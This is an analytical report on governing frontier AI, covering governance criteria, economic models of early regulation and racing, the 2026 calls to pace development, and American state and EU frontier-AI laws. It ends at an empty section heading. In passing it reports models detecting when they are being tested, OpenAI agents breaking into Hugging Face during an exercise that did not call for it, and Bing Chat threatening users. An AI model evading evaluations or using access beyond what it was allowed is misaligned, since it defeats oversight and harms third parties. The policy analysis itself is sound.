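# Good governance as a precondition for beneficial AI: what it requires in practice

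## What good governance of AI means

AI governance is the set of laws, public bodies, company rules and working practices through which people decide how to build and use artificial intelligence. Many researchers, officials and AI companies believe advanced AI will benefit humanity only if it is governed well. The phrase "good governance" comes from development policy, where lenders and aid agencies took it up around 1990 to explain why money improved people's lives in some countries but not in others.

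### From states to companies

The UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) defines governance as the process of making decisions and implementing them, or failing to. It counts lobbyists, lenders, the media and a leader's unofficial advisers as actors alongside government. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) defines governance more narrowly, as the exercise of political, economic and administrative authority to run a country's affairs. ESCAP's definition suits AI better because managers at AI companies decide what to train, when to release it and who gets access.

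ESCAP lists eight characteristics of good governance: participation, the rule of law, transparency, responsiveness, an orientation towards consensus, equity and inclusiveness, effectiveness and efficiency, and accountability. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has adopted the same eight. The World Bank uses six dimensions: citizens' voice and their ability to hold rulers to account, political stability, government effectiveness, the quality of business regulation, respect for the law, and control of corruption. It scores more than 200 economies on them, using surveys of households and firms and the judgments of experts. The scores reflect the perceptions of people who deal with governance in these economies, and the Bank warns that they are often too coarse to guide a particular reform. Neither list sets a threshold for good governance, and ESCAP concedes that very few societies have come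 close to achieving all eight of its characteristics.

These criteria were written for states and fit AI companies unevenly. Accountability applies in full. ESCAP holds that private firms must also answer to the public, and that an organisation is generally accountable to whoever its decisions affect. A company with hundreds of millions of users is therefore accountable to many more people than its shareholders. Lawfulness and competence need little adjustment, but transparency needs an exception because a developer has good reason not to reveal how to defeat its own protections. Somebody independent and competent should see everything, and the public should see as much as it safely can.

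Participation is harder for a company to provide, because people outside it don't elect its board, and consulting customers gives no voice to the people whose jobs its product replaces. ESCAP allows participation through legitimate representatives, which for AI mostly means legislatures and regulators. Governments are also responsible for political stability and consensus-building. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the World Bank's paper on its method, counts the capture of the state by elites and private interests as corruption, and a rich AI company with scarce expertise could capture a state.

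Good governance of AI can be defined as making decisions about the development and use of AI in a way that is accountable, transparent, lawful, competent and open to the people those decisions affect.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term in much this way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, does too. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh choose not to tie the term to a fixed amount of training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model.

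Legislators have to define "frontier developer" precisely, because a company has to know whether a law applies to it. The term means a company that trains frontier models, and laws define it by training compute, revenue or both. If a new training method needs less compute and produces a dangerous model below the legal threshold, the law won't cover that model until someone changes the threshold.

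A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, which a developer or regulator sets in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which helps to judge whether the model has reached a threshold. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as a limit on access, a filter against misuse, a requirement that a human approve certain actions, or security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that a thief would need to run the model). Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a model past a threshold may still pose little risk if its safeguards work. They consider it unclear whether today's safeguards will work for more capable models.

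A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and gives people and models the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% fails about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The figure does not measure how long the model itself works. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

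### Three parts of AI governance

People who call for "AI governance" may want a regulator, a more careful company or better measurements, and it helps to distinguish between these aims.

An institution has authority if it can set rules, demand information or impose consequences. The EU AI Office is an example. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several other developers have signed a code of practice under the EU's AI Act that commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the Office.

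Risk management inside developers means finding and reducing the dangers of their own models. In November 2026, OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, the model had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Because such a tool is as useful to intruders as to the engineers who patch the flaws, it matters who has access to it.

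Monitoring means tracking what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where it interviewed staff and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to redact the resulting report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might speed up other developers. Readers therefore could not check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

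A country can have one part of good governance without the others. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). The assessment uses public information up to the end of August 2026, so it may miss work that governments have not made public. The pattern is still believable, because founding an office is easier than staffing it with people who can test a frontier model.

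### The precondition claim

Stated exactly, the claim is that advanced AI will bring humanity large and widely shared benefits, without severe harm, only under good governance.

The claim that good governance is a precondition for beneficial AI resembles an older one by UNDP, which wrote of poverty and growth in general that "human development cannot be sustained without good governance". On AI, Bengio and colleagues write that "to realise their full potential, risks must be effectively managed". They argue that misuse, malfunctions and social disruption erode trust, and that people who distrust a technology are slower to adopt it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want governance that others can implement and verify, "enabling frontier AI to better serve humanity safely, reliably and responsibly".

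These statements are milder than the slogan. AI could fall short of its "full potential" and still do a great deal of good. Bengio and colleagues report useful applications in healthcare, research and education at a time when most risk management was voluntary, so it is false that AI does no good until someone governs it well. The quotations are also poor evidence for any reading of the slogan, because bodies that exist to study AI risk can be expected to think that managing it matters.

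"Only if" makes good governance a necessary condition. In the strict sense, this means that the probability of broad benefit without severe harm is close to zero unless governance is good. Good governance would also be sufficient if it raised that probability close to one, but this is implausible. It can't replace the research needed to discover medicines, and if researchers have found no reliable way to control a very capable model, a competent regulator can forbid its release but can't make it safe.

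The claim that good governance is strictly necessary for beneficial AI is also hard to defend, because a badly governed world might be lucky. Progress could level off near present capabilities, which Bengio and colleagues consider plausible, and the worst dangers might then never arrive. Development economists have had a similar debate. Critics of the good-governance agenda, including Dani Rodrik, pointed to China, which grew very fast despite corruption and weak checks on its rulers. The agenda's defenders have better evidence elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rajkumar and Swaroop, which found that public health spending reduced child mortality only in countries with strong governance.

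Most evidence can only help show whether good governance makes beneficial AI more likely, and by how much, which is a weaker claim than that good governance is a precondition. That is probably enough for a government deciding whether to act, because it needs to know whether the increase in likelihood justifies what it would take to achieve it.

Versions of the claim also differ in timing. One requires testing a given model and putting safeguards in place before releasing it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, call for dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. A much more demanding version requires adequate institutions before capabilities advance any further, which could mean pacing, the deliberate slowing of development so that safeguards and institutions can keep up.

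Someone can consistently accept the deployment version and reject the stronger one. One reason to go further is that a check at release misses what happens earlier. Anthropic's researchers already use the company's models to help develop their successors, and METR's review covered models that no customer had yet used. The arguments against going further are cost and the risk of locking in poor rules based on limited evidence. That risk is one half of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

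### What is at stake

The most familiar reason to govern AI well is to avoid severe harm. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Compensating victims afterwards would be a poor remedy for such harm.

The gains from AI could also remain unevenly shared. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems weekly in early 2026. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Governance can widen access, for instance through public investment, but it can also restrict it. The vetting that keeps GPT-6 Cyber from criminals may also exclude a small hospital that can't get through the application.

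Good governance also limits the power that AI gives companies and governments. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released that month, and none of them is available for download. Customers can use them only through the vendor, which sets the price and decides when to retire them. Government use of AI raises the same concern, since a system that helps officials make sense of large amounts of data can also help them watch and control people. An authority strong enough to stop an AI company therefore needs checks on its own power.

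### Four questions for judging adequacy

None of the general criteria settles whether a particular law, company policy or monitoring scheme is adequate. The following four questions are this report's own, and the later sections use them for that purpose:

1. Would anyone notice the danger before it did harm?
2. Is the response fixed in advance?
3. Can an outsider check?
4. Can someone compel a stop?

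Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. It also matters that companies decide in advance how to respond to a dangerous ability, because a company that discovers a problem a week before launch has a strong incentive to judge it minor. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore want thresholds set early and the options of human takeover, rollback and shutdown kept open.

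METR's work at Anthropic partly meets the requirement for outside checking, since METR saw the evidence but its readers mostly did not. A developer's promise to pause its own work does not meet the requirement for compulsion, because someone has to be able to stop the work against the developer's wishes.

The four questions are mostly about severe harm. A system of governance could satisfy all of them and still concentrate the gains from AI among a few people, or give an official who abuses it the power to force a stop.

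### Capabilities in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, and PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard. In METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The models' judgment lags behind, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue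 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

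## Theoretical arguments for and against governing early

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to regulate AI. AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A good theory can show which facts would favor acting early, though no theory can settle how dangerous AI is.

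### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a young technology but can't yet foresee the harm it will do, and that by the time the harm is obvious, so much has been built around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

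In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) notes that military criteria, rather than safety or efficiency, steered the choice of nuclear power technology. He suspects something similar of AI, because competition concentrates research on a few architectures. By the time their harms become known, there may be no safer alternative to switch to.

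Collingridge's first premise weakens the case for acting early. If nobody can foresee the harm, an early rule may well target the wrong thing, and rules are hard to change too. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They warn that early choices about a technology's design and governance can constrain later ones, as happened with the internet, and they want legislators to be able to update any legal threshold or replace its metric.

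The second premise fits AI less well than it fitted nuclear power, at least for now. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. A company can withdraw a model this way if it runs the model on computers it controls, but nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded. Withdrawing hosted models will also get harder as hospitals and banks come to depend on them.

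### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more precise argument for delay in a 1974 paper about developing wild land. They considered development that can't be undone and has uncertain long-run costs, where waiting will bring information about those costs. Someone who simply compares expected benefits with expected costs will develop too soon, even if they aren't averse to risk, because the comparison leaves out the value of keeping the choice open, which economists call "option value".

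Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to technologies like generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let p be the probability that it is, and let λ be the rate at which a coming disaster arrives. While nothing bad happens, p falls at the rate λp(1 − p). A planner should let a sector adopt the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds

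p × λ × η × (the discounted cost of being stuck with it after a disaster),

where η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The sectors where a disaster would do least damage therefore go first. The others follow, typically slowly at first and then faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with p at 20%, λ at 5% a year, η at one half, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. A technology that improves faster should therefore spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows as it improves. This result depends on large damages; where damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner. In either case, private firms adopt too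 early if they bear only part of the harm, which is the economic argument for intervening.

The 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as forecasts. They depend heavily on slow learning. At these settings, 20 years without a disaster only lower p from 20% to about 8%. The model also counts every year without a disaster as evidence of safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A safe record is even weaker evidence when the technology keeps changing, because much of it comes from older AI systems.

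Gans has a different objection. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the passage of time alone reveals danger, as if scientists could find it in a laboratory. Gans supposes that people learn about harms by using AI, and that they learn sooner the more they use it. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. A planner who can't learn anything should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below b/d. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw the technology, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of

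(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs imply a plus.) Suppose, for illustration, that d is five times b and δ is 0.9. The limit rises from 20% to about 32%. A planner who thinks harm 30% likely, and who would otherwise refuse AI, should adopt it in order to find out.

Gans compares each case with that of a planner who can't learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

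| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people may learn from early use, but leave this to future work. Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing suits many physical products but works poorly for effects that depend on how people respond. Generative AI might demotivate students at first and later give them personal tutors, and no laboratory could establish which effect is larger. But evaluators can test before release whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and finding this out through use would be too dangerous. Gans's argument is strong for the familiar harms he mostly has in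 mind, such as job losses and misinformation.

### When a test is worth the delay

A small calculation shows how much depends on the size of the possible loss. All its inputs are illustrative. A new system is dangerous with probability 0.1. If it is safe, releasing it now brings a benefit of 10, or 8 after a delay for testing. If it is dangerous, releasing it brings a loss of 200. Releasing it now is worth

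0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

Suppose that a test catches 80% of dangerous systems, that the developer shelves whatever the test catches, and that the test never rejects a safe system. Testing first is worth

0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 3.2.

Shelving the system without a test is worth 0, and testing is better than that only if the test catches more than 64% of dangers. Releasing the system untested is worth −11, so for a developer who would otherwise do that, a test that catches just over 9% of dangers is already an improvement. A mediocre test therefore helps a lot if the company is going to launch anyway, but it doesn't make launching better than shelving the system.

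If the loss is 20 instead of 200, releasing now has the higher expected value, 7 compared with 6.8. The two options are equal at a loss of 22.5, a little over twice the benefit. People who disagree about early testing may agree on all the probabilities and differ only on how bad the worst case is.

Deciding whether to test before release often doesn't require a precise probability of danger. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They have a point, but with a loss of 200 and the same test, testing beats immediate release for any probability above about 1.2%. Gans's argument doesn't support immediate release here either, since with δ at 0.9 his limit is about 9%, just below the assumed 10%.

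The catch rate is the more worrying input because models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. If that cut the rate to 50%, testing and then releasing would be worth −2.8.

### Safety races

A developer might accept all of this and still release early because a rival will. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

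If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, n teams settle at a safety level of µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. Each team cuts its precautions to get ahead, but its rivals do the same, so no team becomes more likely to win.

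The model implies that the teams would gain from a rule binding all of them. With two teams at full enmity, each wins half the time and the winner's AI works half the time, so a team's expected payoff is 0.25. If a rule compelled both to be completely safe, each would still win half the time, but the payoff would double to 0.5. Neither team can achieve this alone, because a team that takes full precautions while its rival doesn't will usually lose. This is an argument for governments to have the rule in place before the race is decided.

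Real competition is less stark, because AI companies release model after model and no single release has yet settled who wins. Customers may also pay for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the strategy of Anthropic, which he runs, as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which induces others to race too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually raises the danger.

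Their least expected result is that information can increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and it is also 67% if they learn each other's. This complicates the case for public monitoring of AI progress and gives some support to Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's findings, that they might speed up other developers. But it is no reason to keep the findings from a regulator who isn't in the race.

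### The calls for pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI developers applied the race argument to their own companies in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories write that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they are requesting tools, not a slower pace now. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, they were asking governments to acquire the option of slowing development later.

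Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

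Amodei's essay of 12 September went further than the letter and called for slower improvement in capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an exercise that did not call for it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months similar behaviour in stronger systems could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that:

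- every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's;
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments seek coordination with other countries, including China.

He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

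Amodei did not always think a slowdown worthwhile. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei considers the letter premature, because the models of the time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His position is consistent, since delay has option value only if people learn something during it. But the argument suits his company, which spent the intervening years developing frontier models, and governments could have used those years to prepare.

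Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Such a voluntary delay is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model, but it doesn't show that a company would hold back for long while its rivals overtook it.

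President Trump refused. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His position assumes that the leading country gains an enormous advantage and that a country that slows down will lose its lead. Amodei accepts much of this. He wants restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft, so that the United States can slow down and stay ahead. China's state-run *Global Times* called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", which suggests how hard the third step would be.

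Other critics thought Amodei too timid. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.

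Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long alignment will take. A country with a small lead can slow down on its own if alignment takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, slowing down alone mostly changes who builds advanced AI first. Nobody has good evidence on how long it will take, which makes the letter's modest request easier to defend than either man's programme.

### Institutional lead time

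Laws take time to write, and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The argument is that a government that waits for clear evidence before starting work will finish after the danger has arrived, so it has to start earlier.

Suppose a law takes 18 months to come into force, and frontier models can manage one-hour tasks when the legislature begins. If the models' time horizons double every four months, they would be able to manage tasks of about 23 hours by the time the law takes effect. If the horizons double every seven months, the figure would be about six hours. Researchers have published estimates near both rates. Pacing that stretched the doubling time from four months to eight would reduce the 23 hours to about five. Danger wouldn't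 necessarily grow at the same rate, because a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into more harm.

Opponents of early rules can use the same arithmetic. If models change this much in 18 months, a law in force today rests on what its drafters knew about much weaker systems, and the faster AI improves, the sooner any detailed rule becomes obsolete. The usual reply is to legislate for conditions instead of particular models. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes "if-then" triggers, so that certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access controls, independent review or suspension. Triggers shorten the delay only if someone can tell when they have been met, and public bodies' ability to do this is untested.

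Lead time also depends on which powers a government already has. Officials used existing export controls to get Anthropic's models suspended in 2026, and Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar. Neither step required a new AI statute. That weakens the claim that government is always too slow, but it strengthens the case for creating the necessary powers early. A general power that officials stretch to cover AI may also have poor safeguards against misuse.

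### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor made the most developed case against restricting AI development in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology advances quickly. They also think that most harm depends on how people use a model, which its developer often can't see. If a model writes an email asking for a password, for example, the email provider is better placed than the model's developer to tell whether it is fraudulent. They argue that limits on who may build powerful models are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that such limits leave society dependent on a few companies, whose failures would then do more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source.

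Gans also favours spending on protection, such as social security, cybersecurity and records that nobody can falsify. In his model, a society that can limit the damage has less need to find out about it early.

This argument is persuasive for fraud and misinformation, but less so for harms that do most of their damage before anyone can respond, such as an engineered pandemic. The attack on Hugging Face also weakens it, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal evaluation, before slow adoption by customers could offer any protection. Resilience also takes time to build. Hospitals can't patch their systems overnight or stockpile vaccines in a week, so those who prefer resilience have as much reason to start early as those who prefer restriction. A government can do both, though money and political attention are limited.

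### Who gains power from early rules

Some opponents worry less that early rules would be mistaken than that they would favor large companies. These companies can afford lawyers and evaluators that a start-up can't, and they have the staff to help write the rules. If compliance costs about the same for companies of any size, regulation protects the leaders from competition.

The race model adds to the worry, because fewer teams usually means less danger in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. Amodei's proposed coordination raises a similar problem. He concedes that some of it would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because rivals who agree to limit how fast they improve their products look much like a cartel. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for restraint, and Alberto notes that some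 readers saw the essay as marketing.

Motives can't settle the question, and those who call for delay have interests too. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies that regulation might affect. A better response to the worry about incumbents is to exempt small developers by setting thresholds for cost or computing power. Casper and colleagues accept that these thresholds are poor proxies for risk, but see little alternative until public agencies can evaluate models well.

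Thresholds do not address the risk that the state will abuse its power. An official who can suspend a dangerous model can also suspend one that embarrasses the government, or threaten to. Published criteria and a right of appeal reduce that risk, and it is easier to insist on them before an emergency than during one. Gans adds that regulation can discourage innovation, even before a rule takes effect. He cites a study which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. However, a duty to report accidents or test models might deter AI developers much less than the prospect of liability deterred implant makers.

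### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reject the evidence dilemma's assumption that governments must wait for evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reason not to share it. After Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because a court may later see the documents. Waiting may therefore produce less evidence than its advocates expect. In earlier disputes, such as those over tobacco, industries also used the demand for proof to delay regulation.

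They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to require labels sooner. They list 15 process goals, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, records of computing power, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully met nine of the 15, and the UK and the United States one each. No country they examined had given courts the power to compare a developer's safety records with those of its peers.

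They answer the objection that such rules burden developers by saying that leading companies have already promised to do much of what the list requires. To the objection that the rules start a slide towards heavier regulation, they reply that if legislators go further, it will be because the information persuaded them. The second reply is better. The first understates the burden, because even if the downside of registration is "practically negligible", as they claim, the same isn't true of the whole list. A compulsory outside assessment, for example, is formally a process rule, but if it takes three months, it causes a three-month delay.

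In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by making companies disclose their safety practices and empowering public bodies to check them. The checking is essential because companies can choose what their reports leave out. Amodei concedes in his September essay that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

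## Legal texts: what developers must do now

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's heaviest duties follow in 2028. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

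A statute is good evidence of what a developer must do and what officials may do if it doesn't, but not of whether the developer complies or whether the officials have enough competent staff to find out. There is little evidence on either of those last two points because most of these laws are very new or not yet in force.

### Four sets of rules

The three states' texts share much of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above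 $500 million in the previous year.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. It has no revenue threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security, or by other means.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
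| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | Code: framework goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Evaluation duty | Whatever the company's own framework provides | Same | Same | Act: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing |
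| Incident-reporting deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit, from 2028 | Code: outside evaluators, with exceptions. Act: the Commission can evaluate models |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | None in the Act | Same as California | EU whistleblower directive |
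| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million, which the company takes in every 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit can also embarrass the company, but the American penalties are too small to outweigh the profit from an early launch.

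The state laws address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws therefore do not cover job losses or large numbers of small frauds.

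Smaller developers get lighter treatment than the definitions suggest. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers, so the start-up can break most of these rules without being fined. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation might then be needed.

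### The "trust but verify" design

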